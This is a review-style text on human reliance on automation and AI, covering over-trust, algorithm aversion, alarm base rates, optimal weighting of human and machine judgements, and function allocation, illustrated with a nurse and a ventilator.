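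Trust does have some effect on how often operators check automation. In the last of Lee's experiments, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. A researcher who wants to show over-trust therefore has to do more than count missed failures. They have to record how often people checked before the failure, work out how often they should have checked, and preferably ask what they thought of the machine.

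Misdiagnosing the cause can also lead to the wrong remedy. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because people who use alerting systems miss things for several reasons. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of those reasons. If a nurse misses faults because she has too many patients, a course on the limits of ventilators will take up her time without solving the problem.

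### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent that edits files, sends messages or places orders may ask its user to approve each action. A high approval rate does not by itself show that the user trusts the agent too much, because most of the proposed actions may be fine. If 98 out of 100 are fine, a user who reads every one carefully will approve 98, and a user who reads none will approve all 100.

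Approving actions unread is sometimes reasonable. Suppose reading a request takes thirty seconds, one request in 100 is wrong, and a wrong action usually takes half an hour to undo. Reading 100 requests would take fifty minutes and save at most thirty. But suppose five of the 100 requests would permanently overwrite data, and a mistake in any of them would destroy a week's work. Reading those five takes two and a half minutes and, if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, saves two hours on average, assuming a forty-hour week and a reader who spots the mistake.

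A sensible user would therefore read the requests that could do lasting damage and approve most of the others without reading them. Researchers can't distinguish that user from one who approves everything unread by looking only at the overall approval rate. They would learn more by measuring how long people look at different requests, or by inserting a few harmful ones and counting how often people approve them. Even then, over-trust would be only one possible reason for approving a harmful request, since the user may have read it and failed to understand it.

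### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

People also reject automation that would help them. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students looked for a target in pictures and could rely on an automated aid, a human aid or themselves. The students were biased towards relying on themselves, and they neglected automated aids more than human ones. After seeing the results, the researchers attributed this difference to the perfect automation schema.

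Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people respond after seeing a statistical model make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used details from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw how well the model did on 15 students, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

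In all five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model predicted better than people did. But people who had watched it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain this, because in one experiment the human forecaster was another participant. The researchers argue that people lose confidence faster in a model than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. This is clear evidence of under-trust, since rejecting the model reduced people's earnings. However, they had to choose one forecaster for all ten rounds, whereas a nurse can usually accept some of a machine's suggestions and reject others.

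Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. In six experiments, ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They did so when making visual estimates, forecasting the popularity of songs and predicting romantic attraction.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because someone can prefer an algorithm's advice before seeing it err and reject it afterwards. Logg and colleagues point out that others have cited the research on how people respond to seeing an algorithm err as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general.

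People's reliance on automation also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, as Lee and Moray's rule would suggest. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. A nurse might therefore prefer the ventilator's settings to a stranger's, but she might prefer her own to the ventilator's, especially if she is highly experienced.

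People's preferences also depend on what they know about the machine's record. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data behind Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge's 2019 claim that patients always prefer a human medical provider to an AI. They found that patients preferred the human only when the two had performed equally well in the past, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it did better.

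*In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people were about equally divided between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others didn't. An average preference of about half can therefore hide the difference between people who respond to evidence and people who don't.

Obvious mistakes damage trust more than others. Madhavan and colleagues found in 2006 that when people catch an automated aid making one, they lose trust in the aid and gain confidence in themselves. By Lee and Moray's rule, both changes make them more likely to do the job by hand. This reaction can be mistaken, because a machine may fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at ones they find hard. A ventilator may misread a loose tube that any nurse would recognise at once, yet adjust the pressure from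 breath to breath far better than a nurse could. The same reaction would be sensible towards a colleague, because somebody who fails at easy tasks will usually fail at hard ones.

### Why people under-use the best aids

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) adds recent evidence that people under-use automation. In the study, 127 people tried to detect a signal with and without a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty, then compared people's accuracy with the best they could have achieved. People fell short in every condition, as they had in earlier research, and by the most when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

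This can happen even if they haven't lost trust in the better aid. Suppose a nurse and an aid answer the same yes-or-no questions, and the nurse can't tell which of her own answers are likely to be wrong. If she accepts the aid's answer in half of the cases where they disagree, her final accuracy will be halfway between her unaided accuracy and the aid's. The table compares that habit with always accepting the better aid's answer.

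| Nurse alone | Aid alone | Nurse accepts the aid's answer in half of disagreements | Accuracy lost compared with always accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 72.5% | 2.5 points |
| 70% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

Her behaviour is the same in all three rows, but she loses more by it when the aid is better or the task is harder for her. The experimenters likewise conclude that people don't increase their dependence on an aid enough when it improves or the task gets harder.

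The same habit could explain why people both over-use and under-use machines. Someone who relies moderately on every aid will rely too much on a bad one and too little on a good one. Her average level of trust might be about right, but it lacks resolution, meaning that it doesn't vary with the differences between machines.

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Parasuraman and Riley warned that even a good detector can give mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Operators who ignore alarms therefore do not necessarily trust the detector too little.

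Suppose a ventilator's alarm detects 95% of blocked tubes and stays silent for 95% of clear ones, and one tube in a hundred is blocked. In 10,000 cases, the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 blocked tubes. It also sounds for 5% of the 9,900 clear tubes, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are true.

A nurse who thinks that any particular alarm is probably false is therefore right. Whether she should ignore it depends on what she would lose by being wrong. If a response takes five minutes, she should respond whenever the expected benefit is worth more than that:

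0.16 × cost of missing a real problem > 5 minutes

The break-even point is about 31 minutes. If missing the problem would at worst mean spending ten minutes replacing a filter, she can reasonably finish what she is doing. If the patient could suffocate, she should go at once, even though five out of six alarms are false. Ignoring the alarm in that case would be disuse, although her estimate of its accuracy was correct.

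The nurse can often improve on both policies by using other information. Suppose she sees that the patient is struggling to breathe. Suppose also that this is four times as common with a blocked tube as with a clear one, whether or not the alarm sounds. The odds that the tube is blocked then rise from 95:495 to 380:495, which raises the probability from 16% to 43%. A nurse who glances at the patient before deciding will respond more slowly than one who runs to every alarm. Researchers who measured only her response time might conclude that she distrusted the alarm, when she was combining it with what she could see.

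The alarm is much more reliable when it is silent than when it sounds. In the same 10,000 cases, it stays silent 9,410 times, and the tube is blocked in only five of those, or about one in 1,900. The nurse can therefore be right to rely heavily on the alarm when it is silent and to doubt it when it sounds. A single rating of her trust in the alarm would not capture both judgements.

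## How much influence to give the operator and the machine

When a nurse and a respiratory therapist disagree about a setting, they decide informally how much each opinion counts, based on earlier cases, what colleagues say about them and how confidently each one speaks. *Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making* (Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard way to measure this influence. Each group member divides 100 imaginary chips among all the members, including herself, according to how much each one shaped her final answers. In the paper's experiments, people with more expertise and more social confidence received more influence. The best performers were better at recognising the experts, while weaker performers spread their chips more evenly.

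Influence in human groups therefore depends partly on confidence, which may have little to do with being right. With automation, a designer can set the influence in advance, for instance by writing a program that takes a weighted average of the nurse's estimate and the ventilator's. The designer then has to choose the weights.

### The best weights for two estimates

Suppose the nurse is taking a patient to another hospital on a portable ventilator, and she and the ventilator each estimate how many minutes the oxygen cylinder will last. Neither tends to guess too high or too low. Her typical error (the standard deviation) is 10 minutes and the ventilator's is 5. If a program gives her estimate the weight w and the ventilator's estimate the rest, and their errors are independent, then:

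joint error² = w² × 10² + (1 − w)² × 5²

The joint error is smallest where the slope of this expression is zero, which means 200w − 50(1 − w) = 0, or w = 0.2. In general, each estimate should get a weight proportional to 1 / error². Here the weights are in the ratio 1/100 to 1/25, or one to four, so the nurse gets 0.2 and the ventilator 0.8.

The joint error is then √20, or 4.47 minutes. Including the nurse's estimate improves on the ventilator's alone, even though her error is twice as large. With equal weights the joint error is 5.59 minutes, which is worse than using the ventilator alone. Any weight for the nurse between 0 and 0.4 gives a smaller error than the ventilator alone, so the designer doesn't need to know the errors exactly.

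The assumption of independent errors matters more. If the nurse and the ventilator both rely on the same pressure gauge, a faulty gauge will mislead them in the same direction. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, her best weight becomes:

w = (5² − ρ × 10 × 5) / (10² + 5² − 2ρ × 10 × 5)

| Correlation between their errors | Best weight for the nurse | Joint error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
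| 0 | 0.2 | 4.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 4.84 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.00 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the program should ignore the nurse, although she is as accurate as before. Above 0.5, her best weight is negative, because her error is likely to be in the same direction as the ventilator's but larger. The program should then move the joint estimate away from hers. A hospital would need a long record of past estimates, and of how long the cylinders actually lasted, before it could sensibly do that.

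### How far people fall short of the best weighting

Many decisions are between two answers, such as whether a bag contains a knife. Signal detection theory measures how well someone tells two states apart with a number called d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance between the average evidence in the two states, divided by the noise in the evidence. A d′ of 0 means guessing. For someone with no bias towards either answer, a d′ of 2 means being right about 84% of the time and a d′ of 3 about 93%. If an operator and an aid make independent errors and combine the full strength of their evidence in the best way, then:

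joint d′ = √(operator's d′² + aid's d′²)

An operator with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 could together reach a d′ of 3.6 and be right about 96% of the time.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come to this. In three experiments, 113 adults judged whether speckled images had more orange or more blue dots. They judged some images alone and others with an aid they knew was right 93% of the time. After every image, they learned whether they had answered correctly.

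The aid raised people's d′ by 0.54 on average. The table compares their results with what they would have achieved by following various strategies.

| Strategy | People's average d′ compared with it |
|---|---|
| Weight both sides' evidence in the best way | 1.00 lower |
| Weight both sides' evidence equally | 0.92 lower |
| Demand the right amount of extra evidence before contradicting the aid | 0.69 lower |
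| Answer "orange" if either side does | 0.46 lower |
| Always follow whichever side is better overall | 0.29 lower |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 lower |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | 0.27 higher |

Equal weights do much better here than they did for the oxygen cylinder because the evidence is already measured relative to each side's own noise. The more accurate side therefore tends to produce larger values and has more influence even when the weights are equal.

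People did somewhat worse than they would have by always relying on whichever was more accurate, themselves or the aid, which for most of them was the aid. In two of the experiments the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, so people could have followed it when the number was high and used their own judgement when it was low. They did no better than people who saw only "orange" or "blue". Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either. Bartlett and McCarley think people probably required less evidence to agree with the aid than to contradict it, but that the difference was too small. A model in which each person followed the aid at a fixed rate fitted the data equally well, but only if those rates were spread almost evenly between 0% and 100%.

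Later experiments found the same shortfall in more realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), people looked for knives in X-ray images with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They did about as well as if they had followed the aid in half the cases where they disagreed with it. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people decided whether two faces matched. People using a facial recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone.

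People fall further short of the best possible result as the aid gets better, as they did in *Leaving money on the table*. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People came close to the best possible result only with the 60% aid.

### What one-way influence does over time

A nurse on a long transfer may look at the ventilator's estimate many times. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a model of how people's estimates change as they repeatedly hear one another's. In each round, each person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates.

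Suppose the nurse first estimates that the cylinder will last 100 minutes, and the ventilator's estimate is 200. She gives the ventilator's estimate a weight of 0.3 and her own current estimate a weight of 0.7. The ventilator does not use her estimate to update its own. After one round, her estimate is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130 minutes. The table also shows what happens if the ventilator updates its estimate with a weight of 0.2 on hers.

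| Round | Nurse, if the ventilator never moves | Nurse, if the ventilator gives her 0.2 | Ventilator, if it gives her 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 130 | 130 | 180 |
| 2 | 151 | 145 | 170 |
| 3 | 166 | 152.5 | 165 |
| In the end | 200 | 160 | 160 |

In the one-way case, the nurse gives most of the weight to her own estimate in every round but still ends up at the ventilator's estimate, because the gap between them shrinks by 30% each round and nothing moves her back toward where she started. A weight of 0.01 on the ventilator's estimate would also take her to 200 eventually, but much more slowly. *Modeling Human-AI Team Decision Making* (Ye, Bullo and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result that if one member influences everyone else, directly or through others, and nobody influences that member, the group ends up at that member's starting position.

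When the nurse and the ventilator influence each other, her share of the final answer is the weight the ventilator gives her divided by the sum of the two weights, or 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4. If her typical error is 10 minutes and the ventilator's is 5, this is twice her best share of 0.2. To give her that share, the ventilator would have to give her a weight of 0.075 per round. Two-way influence therefore doesn't guarantee a good answer, but it lets a designer choose the answer the two will settle on.

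The model does not account for repetition. The ventilator's tenth display of "200" contains no more information than its first, so a careful nurse would not keep moving her estimate towards it. If she followed the model, the weight left on her first estimate would fall to 0.24 after four rounds and 0.17 after five, both close to the ideal of 0.2. Each look after that would make her estimate worse on average. The model also leaves out that people change their weights as they learn and stop when they have to act.

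Averaging the two estimates can be a mistake. If the typical errors really are 10 and 5 minutes, the estimates should usually differ by about 11 minutes. A difference of 100 minutes almost certainly means somebody has misread a gauge or entered the wrong cylinder size. The nurse should find out which estimate is wrong, because an average of 160 minutes would probably be wrong too.

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen developed a version of the model in which people remain partly attached to their first view. Suppose the nurse calculates her new average as before, but each time then moves halfway back to her original 100. Her estimate moves to 115, then to about 120, and settles at about 123, while the ventilator's stays at 200. Because of her attachment, the two estimates can stay apart indefinitely. Whether this helps depends on which estimate is more accurate.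 If the nurse's typical error is 10 minutes and the ventilator's is 5, the best combination of 100 and 200 is 180, so 123 is much too close to her first estimate.

### Teams that choose when to ask the machine

Ye and colleagues studied influence in 30 teams of four people, who answered 45 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and science. Each team had four AI agents that were right between 60% and 90% of the time. Members knew only that every agent was right at least half the time. They answered alone, saw one another's answers, discussed them by text and could then consult one agent. Teams gained four points for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer and each time they consulted an agent. After every five questions, members rated one another's influence and the agents' accuracy.

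The teams consulted an agent on about 26% of the questions. To describe what they did with its answer, the researchers gave each possible answer a score:

score = w × the team's rating of the agent, if the agent chose it + (1 − w) × the combined influence of the members who chose it

They fitted w on 20 of the teams and checked it on the other 10, arriving at 0.9. Suppose a team rates an agent's accuracy at 0.7, and all four members prefer the same other answer. The agent's answer scores 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and the members' answer scores 0.1, so the agent's answer gets 86% of the total score.

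The 0.9 applies only to questions on which the team had already decided to pay for help, so it does not show extreme deference throughout the experiment. Ye and colleagues point out that teams probably asked when they were unsure. If the agents had no influence on the other questions, their average weight over the whole experiment was about 0.26 × 0.9, or 0.23.

Nearly all the benefit of the machine comes from knowing when to consult it, so giving it a weight of 0.9 on every question would misread the result. Suppose a team is confident about three quarters of the questions and gets 90% of those right but only 35% of the others, while the machine gets 75% of both kinds right. The team alone gets 76% right and the machine alone gets 75%. If the team follows the machine only when it is unsure, it gets 86% right.

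The cost of consulting an agent also seems to have mattered. Teams first decided whether to answer or consult an agent, and models that included prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than gains and misjudge small probabilities, predicted this decision much better on the researchers' main measure. Their advantage was small on a simpler measure, based on the probability a model assigned to the team's choice. It is therefore safer to conclude that cost affects how often people consult a machine than that prospect theory explains how.

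### Machines as experts in a group

A machine can also have expert power, influence that comes from people's belief in its expertise. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites an early experiment by Foster and Coovert in which a simulated agent's recommendations, true or not, significantly influenced a group of students.

Zheng and colleagues gave an AI the same formal power as the people in its group. In ten groups, two English teachers and the AI each ranked three school essays, explained their rankings, questioned one another and voted. The AI's scores and explanations came from a real model, but a hidden person followed fixed rules to choose when it spoke. If the two teachers disagreed, the AI's vote could decide the outcome.

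The AI still played a secondary role. The teachers thought it made the decision more objective and fair, but it couldn't respond to their arguments or follow the discussion. Its vote gave it a third of the formal influence, but much of the remaining influence depended on the discussion before the vote. Newer language models can follow a discussion far better, so they may gain more influence than this one even if the voting rules stay the same.

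That would be an improvement only if people recognise real expertise in a machine better than they do in one another. *Expert Power Dynamics in Human–Robot Team Decision-Making* (2026) describes a relevant experiment in which pairs of military cadets rank items for desert survival with advice from either a human or a robot expert. The experiment compares how much influence each expert has and how the cadets assign responsibility.

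### Whether the team beats its better member

A team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

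The results behind the average differed greatly depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks. In recognising birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

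Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. But people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so a simpler possibility is that they give their own view too much weight, whether or not they are better than the machine. Suppose an operator always gives her own estimate a weight of 0.7 and the machine's 0.3. If her typical error is 5 and the machine's is 10, their joint error is 4.6, which is lower than either. If her error is 10 and the machine's is 5, the joint error is 7.2, which is better than hers but worse than the machine's. This fixed weighting produces both patterns in the meta-analysis, even if people judge the machine equally well in both cases. It doesn't fully explain the bird result, though, because a gain of nine points suggests that people knew something about which of the AI's answers to reject.

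The type of task also mattered. Compared with their better member alone, teams did 0.27 worse when they chose between fixed options and 0.19 better when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not, because only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The margins of error of the old and new figures overlap, so this shortfall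 has not clearly grown. But much more capable AI has not eliminated it, and a rule that keeps people's weights fixed while the machine improves would be expected to increase it. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage.

Both analyses compare the team with its better member, but someone could choose that member only by knowing in advance which one was better. A hospital that has never tested its nurses and its ventilator on the same patients doesn't know that. Both analyses also mostly measure average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that including a person who slightly lowers the average may be worthwhile if she prevents rare and very serious errors.

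Experts can also misjudge how much weight to give a machine. In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues published an experiment on how professional radiologists combine AI predictions with their own information. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, and the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own information, an error called automation neglect.

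Giving an AI's evidence too little weight can change a diagnosis. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is eight times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if he doesn't. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, the odds become 8 to 4, a 67% chance. If she gives it only half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by √8, or about 2.8, arrives at 41%, and wrongly judges pneumonia unlikely.

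The weight radiologists give an AI's judgment can change with experience. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported, and by the second year only 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. Patients' death rates did not change. The AI's influence grew, but that could be because radiologists had learned how good it was or because they were checking the scans less carefully. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed.

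### When a person still adds value

Suppose the nurse hears the oxygen cylinder hissing. The ventilator has no sensor for a leak outside it, so she knows its estimate is now far too high. Psychologists call this a "broken leg" case, after Paul Meehl's example, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. Private information like this makes a person valuable even when the machine is better on average.

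The operator can also improve decisions without private information if her mistakes differ from the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and machines may rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. In that case, their errors may overlap more than they seem to, and their agreement confirms very little.

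It also matters who combines the human and AI judgements. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that gains are well documented when a statistical method combines independent judgements from each. Gains are much less dependable when people see the AI's output and decide what to do with it. People in that position have to know when the machine is unreliable, which is a separate skill from being good at the task.

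Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define this skill precisely. If a person always accepts an answer on which she and the machine agree, the team beats both members only if the machine is wrong more often than right when she overrides it, and she was wrong more often than right when she gives way to it. The team beat both members in only three of seven medical studies where clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's and then decided.

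Two of the studies show the difference. The percentages in the last two rows come from the counts that Campagner and colleagues published.

| | Knee scans | Bowel endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% right | 77% right |
| AI alone | 80% right | 73% right |
| Clinicians with AI | 77% right | 80% right |
| Clinicians kept their answer when they were right and the AI wrong | 91% of cases | 64% of cases |
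| Clinicians kept their answer when they were wrong and the AI right | 84% of cases | 23% of cases |

The radiologists who read the knee scans kept their own answer almost regardless of whether they or the machine was right. Their overrides kept 202 correct answers of their own and rejected 238 correct answers from the machine. The endoscopists switched to the machine's answer much more often, but they were far better at choosing when, so their overrides kept 954 correct answers and rejected 251.

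In all four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, but by Campagner and colleagues' counts the clinicians still kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. This suggests that they were willing to overrule the AI but couldn't tell its mistakes from their own. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it.

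### Weights that vary by case

A fixed weight can't make use of this skill. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a strong version of this for yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that both members give well-calibrated probabilities, so that events to which a member gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a decision will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate member, unless the rule nearly always follows the same member.

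The theorem is consistent with the formula for the best weights because the formula assumes that the designer knows how the two members' errors are related, and the theorem covers rules that have to work without that knowledge. Peng and colleagues do find a guarantee for one arrangement, in which one member steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors.

The oxygen cylinder example shows how much a designer can gain by varying the weights. If the ventilator's typical error is 5 minutes on nine transfers out of ten but 30 minutes on the tenth, when the cylinder leaks, and the nurse's is always 10, the best fixed weight for her is about 0.53. The joint error over all transfers is then 7.3 minutes. If the program instead gives her a weight of 0.2 on normal transfers and 0.9 when there is a leak, the joint error falls to 5.2 minutes. This requires somebody to notice the leak, so a button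 for reporting leaks might help this team more than a better formula.

*Learning to Collaborate* (Jie, 2025) describes a program that learns such weights from past decisions. Each person and each AI model has a capability vector, a list of numbers representing what they are good at. A neural network takes these vectors and a description of the case, and produces a weight for each decision-maker. The program multiplies each decision-maker's score for each possible answer by that weight and adds up the results. During training, it compares the outcome with the correct answer and adjusts both the network and the vectors. If one expert knows plants and another knows animals, the network only has to distinguish roughly between plants and animals, and the right expert can identify the exact species. Jie reports that the method outperformed existing ones at classifying images and detecting hate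 speech.

These learned weights are a form of artificial trust, because the machine estimates how good each person is at each kind of case and acts on the estimate. They let influence run both ways, but learning them requires many past decisions by each person for which the correct answers are known. A hospital has few such decisions for a nurse who started last month. The system could also keep giving her a low weight after she has improved, and it can't allow for her being tired tonight unless somebody gives it that information. Where people and machines are good at different parts of a job, splitting the job may be simpler than combining their judgements of the whole job.

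### Who answers for a weighted decision

Suppose the nurse estimates that the cylinder will last 100 minutes, the ventilator estimates 200, and the program combines these into 180. The cylinder runs out after 110. The nurse can say she was nearly right, the manufacturer can say the ventilator only supplied an estimate, and the hospital can say it used an approved program. Nobody judged that the cylinder would last 180 minutes, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible for that number.

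Machines that share in decisions raise the same difficulty in law. Zheng and colleagues cite the argument that giving an AI decision rights challenges existing rules on accountability and liability. They also describe a Hong Kong investment firm that announced in 2014 that an AI would join its board. The AI was only an observer, because Hong Kong doesn't allow non-human board members.

Responsibility can be hidden even without a fixed weight. A nurse who looks at both numbers and writes down 180 may not know how much the ventilator influenced her, and an investigator can't find out afterwards. A written weight at least records the machine's influence, and somebody had to approve it. The objection that a fixed weight hides responsibility is more serious when the hospital holds the nurse fully responsible for a joint decision in which she had only a fifth of the influence. A right to overrule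 the result helps her only if she has the time and information to use it.

Weights that vary by case make the investigation harder, because a neural network may have given the nurse's estimate a weight of 0.2 that night for reasons nobody can explain. If the manufacturer has since retrained the network, running the case again may produce a different weight. A hospital using such a system would therefore need to store the two original estimates and their weights when each decision is made.

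## How dividing the work changes performance

A hospital can divide the work between the nurse and the ventilator instead of combining the nurse's judgement with the ventilator's output on every question. For example, the ventilator might adjust the pressure from breath to breath while the nurse watches the patient and decides when he is ready to breathe without it. Researchers call this division function allocation.

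### Fitts's list and the ironies of automation

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control. It included eleven statements about what people and the machines of the time each did better.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
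| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The Fitts list suggests giving each task to people or machines, whichever does it better. Some entries are out of date, since computers now store far more than people can and recognise many patterns better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* describes how researchers have kept citing the list despite heavy criticism, and argues that it meets six criteria for a good scientific theory, including plausibility.

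But even an accurate comparison of people and machines may be a poor guide to design, because automating one task changes the others. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Monitoring is exhausting, and taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated systems need more training than before.

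Automation can make the work left to people rarer and harder. Suppose a nurse used to set a ventilator's pressure by hand twenty times a shift. With a self-adjusting ventilator, she does it twice a year, both times for a patient the ventilator couldn't manage.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods took the objection further in 2002. They criticised what engineers call MABA-MABA lists, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", for assuming that a machine can take over one task from a person and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The nurse now has to choose a mode, enter the patient's details, set limits and work out why the ventilator has changed the pressure. A designer who only compared how well she and the ventilator set the pressure would miss these tasks. The ventilator may still be a good idea, but the hospital has to test her whole new job.

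### Stages and levels of automation

Automation is also a matter of degree. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work into four stages that a designer can automate separately, each to a lower or higher level.

| Stage | Ventilator with a low level of automation | Ventilator with a high level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Displays every measurement | Selects which measurements to display |
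| Analysing it | Plots the pressure over time | Diagnoses a blocked tube |
| Choosing an action | Lists several possible settings | Selects one setting |
| Acting | Holds the setting the nurse enters | Changes the setting itself |

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels of automation for choosing an action. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests an action, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person vetoes it. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anyone.

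Designers can automate some stages of a task more than others. A ventilator could diagnose the problem by itself and leave the treatment entirely to the nurse, or the nurse could make the diagnosis and let the ventilator choose the settings. Neither design is clearly more automated, because the first automates an earlier stage and the second a later one. Researchers can rank two designs by how automated they are only if one automates at least as much as the other at every stage.

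### What more automation does to performance

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of 1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse.

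| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task after the automation breaks down and the operator takes over | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Other tasks while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. The researchers also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs that operators had lost situation awareness.

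More automation therefore helped with routine work and seemed to make recovery from a breakdown harder. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. Onnasch and colleagues overstated the evidence when they considered the effect fairly conclusively confirmed. They used one-sided tests, which detect an effect only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double the p values, and only the benefit for routine work would remain statistically significant. The best evidence for a trade-off is their report that in eight of the nine experiments that measured both, more automation had a better effect on routine work than on recovery. In the ninth, it affected neither.

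The effect on workload was inconsistent. Six of the 12 experiments found that more automation reduced it, four found no relationship and two found a strong increase. Research on partially automated cars is similarly mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies found that drivers' workload was about the same as in manual driving.

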